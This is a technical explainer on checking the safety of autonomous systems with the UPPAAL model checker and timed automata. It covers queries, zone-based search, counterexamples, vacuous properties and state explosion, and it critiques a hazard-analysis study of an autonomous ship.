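# Checking the safety of autonomous systems with UPPAAL and timed automata

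## Timed automata, safety queries and the model of the environment

Model checking checks whether a system meets a requirement by examining every behaviour that a mathematical model of the system allows. An engineer supplies the model, which defines how the system can move from one state to the next, and expresses the requirement in a formal logic. A program called a model checker searches the states that the model can reach and either confirms the requirement or reports a violation, usually with a run that leads to it. Tests cover only the runs that somebody chose to try, whereas a model checker covers all runs of the model, including those in which two messages cross or a sensor reports at the worst possible moment.

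UPPAAL is a model checker for real-time systems, where the timing of events matters as well as their order. Uppsala University in Sweden and Aalborg University in Denmark develop it jointly. It is well suited to autonomous machines. A vehicle can sense an obstacle, decide to brake and then stop, but still hit the obstacle because it reacted too late. At 10 metres per second, an extra half second of computing adds five metres to the stopping distance. A model without time can show that a stop command always follows a detection, but not that it comes early enough.

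Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks, in the early 1990s, slightly before UPPAAL appeared. Clocks take real values, so a timed automaton has infinitely many states. Alur and Dill showed that a computer can still search them all by dividing the clock values into a finite number of regions. Bouyer, Gastin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Zone-based verification of timed automata* that there are exponentially many regions, too many for practical use. Working tools therefore handle clock values in larger sets, known as zones.

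The first version of UPPAAL appeared in 1995. *Uppaal in a nutshell* (Larsen et al.), an early account, describes its three parts: a modelling language, a simulator and a model checker. Version 5.0, released in 2023, combines four kinds of analysis: exhaustive checking; statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from sampled runs; timed games, in which the tool computes a controller that wins against its environment (UPPAAL TIGA); and learning good strategies (UPPAAL STRATEGO). *UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) explains that all four use the same modelling language but differ in how they resolve the choices that a model leaves open.

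### Clocks, guards and invariants

Behrmann, David and Larsen (2006), in *A Tutorial on Uppaal 4.0*, define a timed automaton as a tuple (L, l₀, C, A, E, I), where

- L is a finite set of locations, the nodes of a graph, and l₀ is the initial one;
- C is a set of clocks, which start at zero and all advance at the same rate;
- A is a set of actions, through which automata synchronise with each other;
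- E is a set of edges between locations, each with an action, a guard and a set of clocks to reset to zero;
- I gives every location an invariant.

Guards and invariants are conditions on clocks, such as x ≥ 2 or x − y < 5, with whole numbers as bounds. UPPAAL adds integer variables, arrays and functions in a C-like syntax. A state of the automaton is a location together with the values of all clocks and variables.

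The automaton can take two kinds of step. In a delay step of length d, it stays in its location l while every clock grows by d, so it moves from (l, u) to (l, u + d), where u stands for the clock values. The invariant of l must hold throughout the delay, that is, for u + d′ at every d′ from 0 to d. In an action step, the automaton follows an edge and no time passes. The clock values must satisfy the edge's guard, and once the clocks it resets are set to zero, the new values must satisfy the invariant of the new location.

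A railway example from the tutorial of Behrmann and colleagues combines these parts. Several trains share a bridge that has room for one, and a gate controller decides which of them may cross. A train begins in the location `Safe`. When it approaches, it signals the controller, resets its clock x and enters `Appr`, whose invariant is x ≤ 20. The edge from `Appr` to `Stop` requires a stop signal from the controller and has the guard x ≤ 10. The edge from `Appr` to `Cross`, the bridge, has the guard x ≥ 10. A stop signal at x = 8 halts the train. At x = 12 the train can no longer take the edge to `Stop` and must enter the bridge within eight time units. At exactly 10 both edges are open, so the model allows either outcome when the signal arrives just as the train reaches the point after which it cannot stop.

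Newcomers most often confuse guards with invariants. A guard permits an edge and never forces it. Only an invariant forces the automaton to move, because it limits how long the automaton may remain where it is. Behrmann and colleagues show the difference with a single location and a loop that resets the clock x:

- With the guard x ≥ 2 and no invariant, the reset can come at any time after 2, or never. The clock can pass 3, or 30,000.
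- With the same guard and the invariant x ≤ 3, the reset always comes between 2 and 3.
- With the guard 2 ≤ x ≤ 3 and no invariant, the reset can come only between 2 and 3, but the automaton may let the moment pass. After that the edge is closed for good and the model is stuck.

If we replace the reset with a brake, the last variant describes a vehicle that can brake in time but does not have to. The checker will find a run in which the vehicle keeps driving.

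### Networks

A UPPAAL model is normally a network of automata that run in parallel, share time and can share variables. They also synchronise over channels. An edge labelled `stop!` in one automaton fires together with an edge labelled `stop?` in another, provided both guards hold. If several pairs could fire, any one of them may be chosen. On a broadcast channel, one sender fires together with every receiver that is able to, and it can fire even if there are none.

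Urgent channels and committed locations also control the passage of time. Time cannot pass while a synchronisation on an urgent channel is possible. Nor can it pass while an automaton is in a committed location, and the next action in the network must leave that location or another committed one. Modellers use committed locations to combine several steps into one.

These rules matter for anything that communicates by radio, because a plain channel is instantaneous and never loses a message. To model a late or lost message, an engineer has to add an automaton for the link between the vehicles, with a clock for the delay and an edge for the loss.

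### Queries

UPPAAL's query language is a fragment of timed computation tree logic (TCTL), a logic for statements about runs. `A` means all runs, `E` at least one run, `[]` every state along a run, and `<>` at least one state along a run. In the examples below, V is the automaton of a vehicle.

| Query | Holds when | Vehicle example | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| `A[] p` (invariance) | every reachable state satisfies p | `A[] not V.Collided`: the vehicle never collides | counterexample if it fails |
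| `E<> p` (reachability) | some run reaches a state with p | `E<> V.AtGoal`: the vehicle can reach its goal | witness if it holds |
| `A<> p` (inevitability) | every run reaches a state with p | `A<> V.AtGoal`: the vehicle reaches its goal whatever happens | counterexample if it fails |
| `E[] p` (potentially always) | some run satisfies p throughout | `E[] V.Driving`: the vehicle may never need to stop | witness if it holds |
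| `p --> q` (leads-to) | after every state with p, each continuation reaches q | `V.ObstacleSeen --> V.Stopped`: a sighting always ends in a stop | counterexample if it fails |
| `A[] not deadlock` | no reachable state leaves the network without a further action, however long it waits | vehicle and surroundings never get stuck | counterexample if it fails |

A single reachable collision refutes `A[] not V.Collided`, so the checker can stop searching when it finds one. To confirm the query, it must search the whole state space, and no single run can prove the result. UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* describes the reverse for `E<>`, where one state that satisfies the property confirms the query and refuting it requires the full search.

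UPPAAL produces no trace unless the user requests one. According to UPPAAL's *Options Menu*, the user can choose any trace, the one with the fewest transitions, or the one that takes the least time. But requesting a trace makes the checker handle one query at a time and switch off symmetry reduction, a technique that saves work on models with many identical components.

Queries about what must eventually happen have their own pitfalls, because their counterexamples can be loops or runs that stay in one location forever. Behrmann and colleagues give an example in Fischer's protocol, by which several processes take turns using a shared resource. The query that every process which requests the resource eventually gets it fails even without competition between processes, because the waiting location has no invariant and a process may wait there forever.

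Leads-to also sets no deadline, so a vehicle that stops an hour after seeing an obstacle satisfies `V.ObstacleSeen --> V.Stopped`. Checking a deadline requires a clock. If clock x starts from zero when braking begins, `A[] V.Braking imply x<=3` holds only if braking never lasts longer than three time units. The query `sup{V.Braking}: x`, listed in UPPAAL's *Syntax of Symbolic Queries*, returns the longest braking time that the model allows, which is often more useful to a designer.

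### The environment is part of the model

On a plain channel, an automaton can take an edge labelled `press?` only when another automaton takes a matching `press!` edge. The tutorial's smallest example is a lamp that turns on when its button is pressed and becomes bright if a second press follows within five time units. Without a second automaton for the user, the lamp never turns on, and any query about it covers only behaviour in which it is off. UPPAAL therefore needs a closed model, which includes the system being checked and everything that acts on it. For the lamp, the environment is an automaton with one location and a `press!` loop, which the user may take at any time or never.

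Every proof therefore shows only that the requirement holds if the environment behaves as modelled. For the gate controller, the environment is the trains. The proof that at most one train is ever on the bridge assumes that every train signals its approach and halts safely if the stop signal comes within 10 time units. It also assumes that the trains' signals arrive instantly and are never lost. The proof does not apply to a heavy freight train that needs the stop signal within 7 units.

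Different queries depend on different assumptions. Each train in the model leaves the bridge between 3 and 5 time units after entering it. The upper limit hardly matters for the query about collisions, since the controller waits for a signal that the bridge is free. But the query that an approaching train eventually crosses, `Train1.Appr --> Train1.Cross`, depends heavily on the limit, because without it one train could stay on the bridge forever while the others queue.

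That limit is an invariant. In a vehicle's automaton, an invariant is an obligation that the engineers can try to meet by building the vehicle properly, but in the automaton of a pedestrian or another driver, it is an assumption about someone they can't control. If the pedestrian's location "on the road" has the invariant x ≤ 4, the model contains only pedestrians who clear the road within four time units.

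Modellers can weaken such assumptions by leaving choices open. The lamp example doesn't limit when the user presses the button, so a proof about the lamp covers users who press it slowly, rapidly or never. UPPAAL also allows an edge to take any value from a range, such as an obstacle speed from 0 to 3, and an exhaustive check then covers every value in that range. Giving the environment more freedom makes a safety proof more valuable but harder to obtain.

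### Over-approximation

An over-approximation is a model that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more. If no run of the larger model reaches a bad state, no run of the original does either, so an `A[]` safety property proved for the larger model also holds for the original. A counterexample found in the larger model may not be possible in the original, because it may use one of the added behaviours.

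In the informal description of the railway example, a train past the stopping point takes a further 10 time units to reach the bridge, but in the automaton it may enter the bridge at any moment between 10 and 20. The looser timing is simpler to model, and a proof that no two trains meet under it also covers trains that follow the informal description.

A model of the environment that is too loose gives useless results. Dolog and colleagues report on a computer network whose devices send at fixed times and whose clocks may drift apart. When the model gave each device a fixed offset, the schedule met its deadlines for offsets of up to two ticks. When the model instead let each event come early or late independently, the checker reported missed deadlines even with perfect clocks.

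UPPAAL itself can also over-approximate the reachable states. One option saves memory by replacing the union of several zones with a single larger zone. Even without this option, UPPAAL over-approximates models with stopwatches, which are clocks that can pause. In both cases, it may return "maybe satisfied" with a trace that may be impossible in the model as written. Another option, under-approximation, searches only part of the state space, so it can find real collisions but cannot prove that none are possible.

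### Vacuous properties

A query can hold for reasons unrelated to safety. `A[] V.ObstacleSeen imply V.Braking` holds for a vehicle that always brakes when it sees an obstacle. It also holds vacuously if the vehicle's sensor is missing from the model, because `V.ObstacleSeen` is then never true. Similarly, a vehicle that never leaves its parking space satisfies `A[] not V.Collided`, and a model that gets stuck after two steps satisfies nearly every safety query because nothing happens after that.

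Behrmann and colleagues describe a fault of this kind in the gate controller. If a programmer makes the controller read the second entry in the queue of waiting trains instead of the first, all the safety queries still pass because two trains are never on the bridge at once. But the train at the head of the queue never gets its signal to go. The mistake shows up only in the queries that check whether every train eventually crosses.

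The usual precautions take little effort. For each condition in an implication, a reachability query such as `E<> V.ObstacleSeen` checks that the condition can occur. `A[] not deadlock` detects most models that get stuck. Dolog and colleagues also recommend trusting a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken version of the model. This guards against vacuity but does not show that the property expresses the right requirement.

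### Sampling runs instead of searching them all

For models that are too large for an exhaustive search, or that contain physics clocks cannot express, UPPAAL offers statistical model checking. It simulates many random runs and estimates the probability that a property holds, with a confidence interval. According to UPPAAL's documentation, each automaton in a run draws a delay, uniformly up to the limit if its invariant sets one, and otherwise from an exponential distribution whose rate the modeller supplies. The automaton with the shortest delay then moves along a randomly chosen edge. UPPAAL's *Verifying Requirements* gives the Clopper–Pearson method for computing the confidence interval, which is conservative by design.

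Statistical checking can handle a much wider range of models, including those with differential equations and floating-point numbers, but it requires new assumptions. An exhaustive check covers every behaviour the obstacle's automaton allows, whereas a statistical check samples those behaviours at random and so seldom includes the worst one.

Sampling can also miss rare faults. In the network study, a protective gap before a time slot was one unit too short, and a deadline was missed in 3 of 2,000 simulated runs. At that rate, a batch of 300 runs would show no failure about 64 per cent of the time. The exhaustive search found the fault in half a second.

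### From a hazard to a query: an autonomous ship

UPPAAL's users have to supply the requirements, which in practice come from a hazard analysis. Much can go wrong in translating a sentence about danger into a formula. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hazard Analysis Result Verification for Autonomous Ships*, carried out the whole process, from hazard analysis to formula, for a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board. They started from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control actions, which are commands that cause a hazard because they are given wrongly, too late, for too long or not at all.

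The scenario was collision avoidance. The ship's bridge system sends course and speed commands to the system that runs the engine and rudder, and the analysis of this link produced seven unsafe control actions. In the first, the bridge system gives no course or speed command although there is a risk of collision and the ship is the give-way vessel, which must keep clear under the rules of the sea.

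Zhou and colleagues built a network of seven automata, including the shore control centre, the bridge, the autonomous navigation system and the motion of the ship. They traced the missing command to four possible causes: the command is lost on the way, it arrives but is not executed, the engine system fails to respond, or the ship's motion does not change. They wrote a reachability query for each cause. The query for an unexecuted command uses `E<>` to check whether the model can reach a state in which at least one of two conditions holds. The first is `IBS.Mancontrol imply not AEMC.Receive_cmd`, where IBS is the bridge system and AEMC is the engine and steering system. The second has the same form, with the navigation system sending the command.

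All 11 queries for the seven unsafe control actions passed. An `E<>` query passes when the state it describes is reachable, so these results are not evidence that the ship is safe. Zhou and colleagues took them as confirmation that the hazards exist and that the analysis had identified them correctly.

The result is weaker than that, because the queries are nearly vacuous. "p implies not q" is true in every state where p is false. The query above therefore holds as soon as the bridge system is in any location other than `Mancontrol`, for instance on standby, when no command has been given or lost. A ship whose commands always arrive would also satisfy it. The queries also leave out most of the hazard. None mentions the give-way role or the risk of collision. The queries for a command that comes too late contain no clock. Three of the formulas for a missing command are reused for the opposite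 error, in which a ship that should hold its course gives a command.

The checks on the model itself have similar gaps. The study lists `A[] not deadlock` as the test that all states are reachable, but a network can be free of deadlock and still contain locations that no run enters. The query for the engine system's normal operation is that it eventually reaches standby, reporting, receiving or execution. If the automaton starts on standby, the initial state already satisfies this query.

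A query closer to the original sentence would join the conditions with "and" and use a clock to measure the time without a command: `E<> giveway and risk and not commanded and w>5`. Here `giveway` and `risk` record the situation, `commanded` records whether a command has gone out, and the clock `w` starts from zero when the risk arises. The safety requirement for a corrected design is then `A[] not (giveway and risk and not commanded and w>5)`. Even a proof of that requirement would hold only for the environment that Zhou and colleagues chose, in which both ships can manoeuvre, so it would not cover a vessel adrift without power.

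## How UPPAAL searches all behaviour and produces a counterexample

UPPAAL searches a model using zones, which are sets of clock values described by a few inequalities, because clocks take real values and the model's states cannot be examined one at a time. It moves whole zones along the edges of the model. UPPAAL's documentation page *Verifier* calls this on-the-fly exploration, because the checker generates the zones while it looks for a violation and does not need the complete state space beforehand.

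A small example is enough to show each step. A robot R drives along a corridor and an obstacle O moves towards its path. R has the clock x and the locations `Driving`, `Sensing`, `Braking` and `Stopped`. O has the clock y and the locations `Away`, `Approaching` and `Arrived`. The model has four kinds of event:

- **appear**: at any time, the obstacle moves from `Away` to `Approaching` and the robot from `Driving` to `Sensing`. Both clocks restart at zero.
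- **report**: the sensor reports the obstacle and the robot starts to brake. `Sensing` has the invariant x ≤ 3, so the report comes within 3 time units. It resets x.
- **stop**: the robot comes to rest. `Braking` has the invariant x ≤ 4 and the edge to `Stopped` has the guard x ≥ 2, so braking takes 2 to 4 time units.
- **arrive**: the obstacle reaches the robot's path. The guard is y ≥ 8, and `Approaching` has no invariant, so the obstacle may also arrive much later or never.

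The query is `A[] O.Arrived imply R.Stopped`: the obstacle never arrives before the robot has stopped.

### Zones and difference-bound matrices

While the robot is sensing, x and y are equal because the same event reset both. When the report comes, x returns to zero and y keeps its value, which is between 0 and 3. y then stays ahead of x by that amount, so the possible clock values during braking are 0 ≤ x ≤ 4 and 0 ≤ y − x ≤ 3. This set, called a zone, contains infinitely many pairs of clock values, and its bounds on y − x give the range of possible delays before the report.

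A symbolic state combines a zone with one location for each automaton and one value for each integer variable. Behrmann and colleagues explain that UPPAAL's simulator displays symbolic states because it could never list the individual states.

The usual way to store a zone is a difference-bound matrix, a square table of upper limits on differences between clocks. An artificial clock that always reads 0 turns a limit on one clock into a limit on a difference. For the braking zone, the entry in each row and column is the largest possible value of the row's clock minus the column's clock:

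| | 0 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **x** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **y** | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The 3 in the bottom row means y − x ≤ 3. The 7 beside it means y ≤ 7, a limit that isn't written in the model but follows from x ≤ 4 and y − x ≤ 3. To find such implied limits, the checker treats the entries as edge lengths in a graph and computes the shortest path between every pair of nodes, for example with the Floyd–Warshall algorithm. The resulting matrix has the tightest possible limits for the zone and is called a normal form.

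Bouyer and colleagues describe how the number of steps needed for operations on these matrices grows with the number of clocks, n. The number of steps is proportional to n for resetting a clock or letting time pass. It is proportional to n² for adding a single clock condition to a matrix in normal form or testing whether one zone lies inside another, and to n³ for computing the normal form from scratch.

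A zone is empty when the bounds along some round trip through its matrix add up to a negative number. Suppose UPPAAL checks whether the obstacle can arrive during braking. The zone already has the bound y − 0 ≤ 7, and the guard y ≥ 8 is the same as 0 − y ≤ −8. The bounds from y to 0 and back add up to 7 − 8 = −1, so no clock values satisfy both conditions.

### The search

The checker keeps a waiting list of symbolic states that it has found but not yet examined, and a passed list of those that it has examined. In the pseudocode below, l stands for the locations of all automata together.

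```
waiting := [ (l0, Z0) ]
passed  := [ ]
while waiting is not empty:
    remove a symbolic state (l, Z) from waiting
    if (l, Z) contains a state that breaks the query:
        return the edges that led to (l, Z)
    if passed contains some (l, P) with Z inside P:
        go on to the next symbolic state
    add (l, Z) to passed
    for each edge e from l to m:
        S := successor(Z, e)
        if S is not empty:
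            add (m, extrapolate(S)) to waiting
return "the query holds"
```

To compute the successor zone, the checker keeps only the clock values that satisfy the guard, applies the resets and keeps the values that satisfy the invariant of the new location. It then lets time pass and applies that invariant again. For the report in the example, the starting zone is x = y with both at most 3. The reset gives x = 0 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 3, and letting time pass up to x = 4 gives the braking zone.

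The inclusion test lets the checker skip most of the work. If an earlier zone at the same locations contains the new one, every run that continues from the new zone could also continue from the earlier one, so the checker can drop the new zone. It has to compare each new zone with all stored zones at the same locations, which Bouyer and colleagues identify as the most computationally demanding part of a step. UPPAAL's progress window shows the load of its "passed-waiting list" during the search.

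For the robot and the obstacle, the search finds five symbolic states:

| | Robot | Obstacle | Zone | Reached by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Driving` | `Away` | x = y, x ≥ 0 | start |
| 2 | `Sensing` | `Approaching` | x = y, 0 ≤ x ≤ 3 | appear |
| 3 | `Braking` | `Approaching` | 0 ≤ x ≤ 4, 0 ≤ y − x ≤ 3 | report |
| 4 | `Stopped` | `Approaching` | x ≥ 2, 0 ≤ y − x ≤ 3 | stop |
| 5 | `Stopped` | `Arrived` | x ≥ 5, y ≥ 8, 0 ≤ y − x ≤ 3 | arrive |

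The checker also tries the arrival edge while the robot is still moving. During sensing y is at most 3 and during braking at most 7, so the guard y ≥ 8 leaves an empty zone in both cases. The waiting list is then empty, and UPPAAL confirms the query. The robot always stops by y = 7, before the earliest possible arrival of the obstacle at y = 8.

### Why the search ends

This model has no loop, so its search must end. Most controllers have loops, which can make a search produce new zones forever. For example, the stopping edge could reset x, and the stopped robot could poll its sensor once per time unit and reset x each time. While the obstacle has not arrived, y keeps growing. At first y − x lies between 2 and 7, after one poll between 3 and 8, after two between 4 and 9, and so on. None of these zones contains the next, so the inclusion test never succeeds.

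Extrapolation stops the sequence. The model compares y only with 8, and the guard y ≥ 8 is true whether y is 9 or 9,000, so the checker can discard upper limits above 8. After two polls, the zone becomes y − x ≥ 4 with no upper limit. The zone after three polls, y − x ≥ 5, lies inside it, so the checker can stop exploring the loop. Since extrapolation uses only bounds up to the largest constants in the model, each combination of locations and values has finitely many possible zones.

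Bouyer and colleagues state that, for models that compare clocks only with constants, the search terminates, finds every reachable location and reports no unreachable ones. Refined versions of the extrapolation discard more detail. One uses separate constants for each location, and another distinguishes guards that set a lower bound on a clock from those that set an upper bound. UPPAAL normally uses its Automatic setting, which, according to its documentation, selects the coarsest extrapolation that preserves the property being checked. A user may force a coarser one for speed, but the search then over-approximates the model's behaviour.

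Queries about what must eventually happen are harder to check. A safety search can discard a zone that lies inside a larger one, because the smaller zone adds no reachable states. But if the checker joined the two zones while looking for an infinite run, it could create a loop that no run follows. The basic method therefore requires zones to be equal before joining them, and Bouyer and colleagues report that this produces substantially more zones. Restricted forms of the inclusion test avoid some of the extra zones.

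### How a counterexample arises

Suppose the sensor may take up to 5 time units. The braking zone then allows y − x ≤ 5, and y can reach 9 before the robot stops. The round trip for the arrival guard now adds up to 9 − 8 = 1, which is not negative, so a zone remains with x ≤ 4, y ≥ 8 and y − x ≤ 5. In this zone, the obstacle has arrived while the robot is still braking. Breadth-first search returns the three-step trace appear, report, arrive. No shorter run violates the query, because y is at most 5 before the report.

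With a sensor delay of up to 4, the round trip adds up to exactly 0 and the zone shrinks to the single point x = 4, y = 8. The sensor reports at the last permitted moment and the brakes take as long as they can. The obstacle arrives at the instant the robot would stop, and the model allows the arrival to happen first. UPPAAL reports this violation like any other, because an exhaustive search doesn't weigh runs by likelihood. The engineers have to decide whether such a tie counts as a collision. If it doesn't, the guard y > 8 rules out the violation.

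Improbable counterexamples can be a bigger problem in other fields, such as security. In *Timed Analysis of Security Protocols*, Corin, Etalle and colleagues used UPPAAL to look for attacks on authentication protocols. They described a successful attack as a state, such as one in which a secret has leaked, and the trace to that state gave the steps of the attack. But the intruder in their model could always guess the right values and times, even when the real chance of doing so was negligible. They concluded that for attacks that depend on measuring response times, they needed a checker that also handles probabilities.

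If the sensor limit is 3 again and real obstacles can arrive from y = 6, but the guard in the model still reads y ≥ 8, UPPAAL confirms the query as before. The proof is still correct for the model, but it no longer covers the real corridor, where an obstacle can arrive at 6 and the robot may be moving until 7. Searching the model cannot reveal this, because no obstacle arrives before 8 in any of its runs. When the engineers change the guard to y ≥ 6, UPPAAL returns the three-step trace again. If they leave the guard unchanged, something has to detect the broken assumption while the robot is operating. The proof also assumes that the robot's clock is accurate.

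Counterexamples can help find such assumptions. In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet checked the decision rules of a drone that inspects electricity pylons, using five checkers other than UPPAAL. They began checking each property with no assumptions, so every reading could change arbitrarily between steps. When the checker returned a counterexample, they looked for an assumption that ruled it out, added that assumption and reran the check, until the property held.

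Their list includes the assumptions that the drone changes its location only while flying, which is close to a physical fact, and that the communication link is never lost, which a radio failure would violate. The checker does not test these assumptions, so somebody has to judge separately whether each one will hold in practice.

### From a symbolic trace to actual times

A symbolic trace gives the order of events and a zone after each. Replaying it with concrete times requires choosing a delay before each step. In the example with a sensor delay of up to 5, let d₁ be the time from appearance to report and d₂ the time from report to arrival. These delays must satisfy d₁ ≤ 5, d₂ ≤ 4 and d₁ + d₂ ≥ 8.

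Choosing delays from the beginning can produce a run that doesn't violate the query. For example, the model allows a report after 2 time units, but the robot then stops by y = 6, before the obstacle can arrive. Working backwards from the arrival avoids this. At arrival, y must be at least 8 and x at most 4, so y must be at least 4 when braking begins. The report must therefore come when y is between 4 and 5. In one such run, the obstacle appears at time 0, the sensor reports at 5 and the obstacle arrives at 8, when the robot has been braking for 3 time units.

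UPPAAL's simulator helps with the same narrowing. Behrmann and colleagues explain that when the user selects a step, the simulator shows only the clock values from which that step is possible. UPPAAL 5 also has a Concrete Simulator with a Gantt chart, which shows events along a time axis.

Bouyer and colleagues note that extrapolation weakens what a zone guarantees. At least one of its points lies on a real run, but others may not, so an arbitrary point from the last zone may not be reachable. The delays have to satisfy the guards and invariants along the whole trace.

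### Search order and the choice of trace

The pseudocode does not specify which symbolic state leaves the waiting list next. Breadth-first search takes the oldest, so it examines everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away. Depth-first search takes the newest and follows one run until it can go no further. Random depth-first search does the same but shuffles the successors, so two searches of the same model may return different traces.

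| Order | `verifyta` option | When UPPAAL's documentation recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth first | `-o0` | full searches; shortest or fastest traces |
| Depth first | `-o1` | when a trace probably exists |
| Random depth first | `-o2` | usually the best choice when a trace probably exists |

`verifyta` is the command-line version of the checker. The numbers come from UPPAAL's documentation of its guided search options, and the recommendations come from its description of the options menu. In UPPAAL 4.1.26, `-t 1 -o 0` requests a shortest trace with breadth-first search, according to the source code of pyuppaal, a Python interface to the tool. Options change between versions, so UPPAAL's manual recommends checking those of the installed version with `verifyta --help`.

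When a query holds, every search order gives the same answer, but the amount of work may differ. If the checker finds a large zone early, the inclusion test lets it skip any smaller zones inside it that it finds later. If it finds the smaller zones first, it explores them and then the large one as well.

When a query fails, the search order affects how long the trace is, and so how easy it is to read. Among UPPAAL's industrial cases, Behrmann and colleagues list an error in a Bang & Olufsen audio/video protocol with a trace of more than 2,000 steps. A shortest trace can also answer an optimisation question. *A First Introduction to Uppaal* describes a puzzle in which six girls each know one secret and share everything they know in every conversation. The query checks whether the model can reach a state in which all of them know everything, and the shortest trace to that state gives the minimum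 number of conversations, which is eight.

UPPAAL's Shortest and Fastest settings can return different traces. Suppose the obstacle in the example of the robot with the slow sensor can also accelerate on its way, which adds a step and lets it arrive from y = 7. The shortest trace is still appear, report, arrive, which takes 8 time units. The fastest is appear, accelerate, report, arrive, which has four steps but takes 7 time units. The shortest trace is simpler to explain, but the fastest may be more useful to a safety engineer because it shows the least time in which things can go wrong.

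### The cost of covering everything

Alur and Dill proved in their original work that deciding whether a timed automaton can reach a given location is PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve the problem using memory polynomial in the size of the model, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other solvable in polynomial memory. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. Zones greatly reduce the computation needed for typical models, but they don't change this worst case.

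In practice, the clocks are often the smaller difficulty. Bouyer and colleagues find in their experiments that, with good extrapolation, each discrete state usually has few zones. The major bottleneck is the number of discrete states, which are combinations of locations and variable values. This number can multiply with each added automaton, a problem called state explosion. Ten automata with five locations each have 5¹⁰ combinations, almost ten million, even without variables.

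The growth in the number of states is easy to measure in the puzzle about secrets, because the model by Behrmann and colleagues contains no clocks. With n girls there are n² facts of the form "this girl knows that secret", so there are up to 2^(n²) combinations, which is about 34 million for five girls and 69 billion for six. Checking their first model took 0.6 seconds for four girls, and 498 seconds and 3 gigabytes of memory for five.

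Three changes to the model reduced the five-girl case to 0.3 seconds and 22 megabytes: marking an intermediate location as committed, so that one call could not begin in the middle of another; removing a redundant choice of partner; and resetting a variable once its value no longer mattered. The last change is useful in almost any model, because UPPAAL treats two states that differ only in a leftover value as different states. In the train and bridge example, resetting the queue's leftover values made the check about five times faster. UPPAAL does this automatically for clocks in most cases, but not for integer variables.

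Symmetry reduction exploits identical components. If two delivery robots run the same program and nothing depends on their ID numbers, a state with robot 1 waiting and robot 2 driving is equivalent to the state with the roles exchanged, so the checker needs to store only one of them. With six interchangeable components, one stored state can stand for up to 720. To use the technique in UPPAAL, the modeller gives the identifiers a `scalar` type, which prevents the model from treating individual components differently.

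Symmetry reduction cut the time for six girls to 3.4 seconds, from 63 seconds for an optimised model of the same kind without it. Seven girls took 399 seconds and 1.1 gigabytes of memory. The sweep-line method, which uses a measure of progress to discard states that the search has moved past, reduced this to 29 seconds and 108 megabytes. The growth was still exponential, which Behrmann and colleagues say is unavoidable.

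Symmetry reduction helps little with a convoy of autonomous vehicles in which one leads and the others follow in order, because such a convoy has little symmetry. UPPAAL also turns symmetry reduction off when the user asks for a trace, so it may find that a large fleet violates a query and then run out of memory while producing the trace that shows how.

Checkers without clocks have another powerful technique, partial-order reduction. If two components act independently, the order of their actions makes no difference, so the checker explores only one order. Clocks make the order matter, because if one action resets clock x and another resets clock y, then afterwards x ≥ y if x was reset first and y ≥ x if y was. Behrmann and colleagues state that UPPAAL does not support partial-order reduction and suggest committed locations as a manual substitute. Bouyer and colleagues describe attempts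 to give each component its own local time, but finite abstractions compatible with the reduction exist only for some classes of model.

An engineer can also replace part of a system with a simpler automaton. Behrmann and colleagues use a chain of four processes, each of which passes a signal on after at least 2 time units and then does some internal work. To show that the signal takes at least 8 units in total, an engineer only needs to know that each pair of processes takes at least 4. A separate UPPAAL query checks that the simpler automaton covers everything the pair can do. UPPAAL then doesn't have to explore the internal work in the main check.

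Other kinds of checker may do better when most of a model's complexity is in its discrete part. Dinh and Holvoet compared five checkers on a drone model whose 16 state variables had 221,184 combinations of values, and the drone's environment could move between these combinations in many ways. Only Alloy and NuSMV verified all the properties. Both represent large sets of states by logical formulas, whereas SPIN, which failed on some properties, builds states one by one. The comparison did not include UPPAAL, but it also lists discrete states one by one, so a similar model would probably be difficult for it too.

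### A comparison on communicating vehicles

Arcile, Klaudel and Devillers (2019), in *Dynamic exploration of multi-agent systems with timed periodic tasks*, compared UPPAAL with a search designed for autonomous vehicles that exchange messages. They used three highway models from their earlier framework VerifCar, which is built on UPPAAL. The largest has 285,944 states. In it, three vehicles share 500 metres of a two-lane road with a joining lane. Vehicle A starts at 30 metres per second, B is ahead of it in the other lane at 15, and C joins at 20. The goal for all three is to finish in the right-hand lane.

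Their program searches depth-first and ranks the waiting states by a heuristic, a rough estimate of how close each one is to the goal of the query. For a collision between vehicles A and B, it first explores the states in which one is approaching the other fastest. Many orders of events lead to the same state, and an ordinary depth-first search without a record of visited states explores that state repeatedly. The program therefore merges duplicates at regular points in time, when all vehicles have completed certain tasks.

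The heuristics clearly sped up the search within their own program. Breadth-first search took 95 seconds to find a state in which the time to collision between A and B drops to zero. Depth-first search took 277 to 483 seconds without a heuristic and 13 seconds with one. For three other queries that were hard to satisfy, the heuristic search took 103 to 149 seconds.

UPPAAL took about 106 seconds to build the state space and then answered almost at once if the state in question existed. If it did not exist, UPPAAL took between 34 and 370 seconds, depending on the query, while a full depth-first search in the new program took 667 seconds. The 106 seconds is odd, because Arcile and colleagues measured 379 seconds for UPPAAL's full exploration of the same model. The general result is still plausible, because a good heuristic helps to find a collision but cannot help to show that there is none,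 which requires searching the whole state space.

The comparison also exposed limits in what UPPAAL could express:

- **Numerical limits.** Arcile and colleagues wanted the smallest time to collision and the range of travel times. They found these values with UPPAAL by repeated yes-or-no queries, halving the interval each time, which took 3,553 seconds. Their own program collected them in a single pass of 708 seconds.
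- **Nested queries.** They asked whether A can still arrive ahead of C after A and B have come within one second of a collision. UPPAAL's query language does not allow one reachability query inside another.
- **Fractions.** Exhaustive checking in UPPAAL worked with integer variables, so they had to round positions and speeds.

The first two limits have workarounds. UPPAAL's `sup` query can replace some of the repeated queries. The modeller can turn the nested query into an ordinary one by adding a variable that switches on at the dangerous moment and stays on. The query `E<> danger_seen and A_before_C` then checks the same property, although the extra variable can double the number of states. Rounding is the more serious problem for physical systems, because a proof about rounded positions holds for the real ones only if the modeller rounds in a safe direction.

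The heuristic program can report that two vehicles may collide, but it does not give the run that leads to the collision. It discards most of the states it visits, and Arcile and colleagues chose not to have it return traces.

### Whether the checker itself is right

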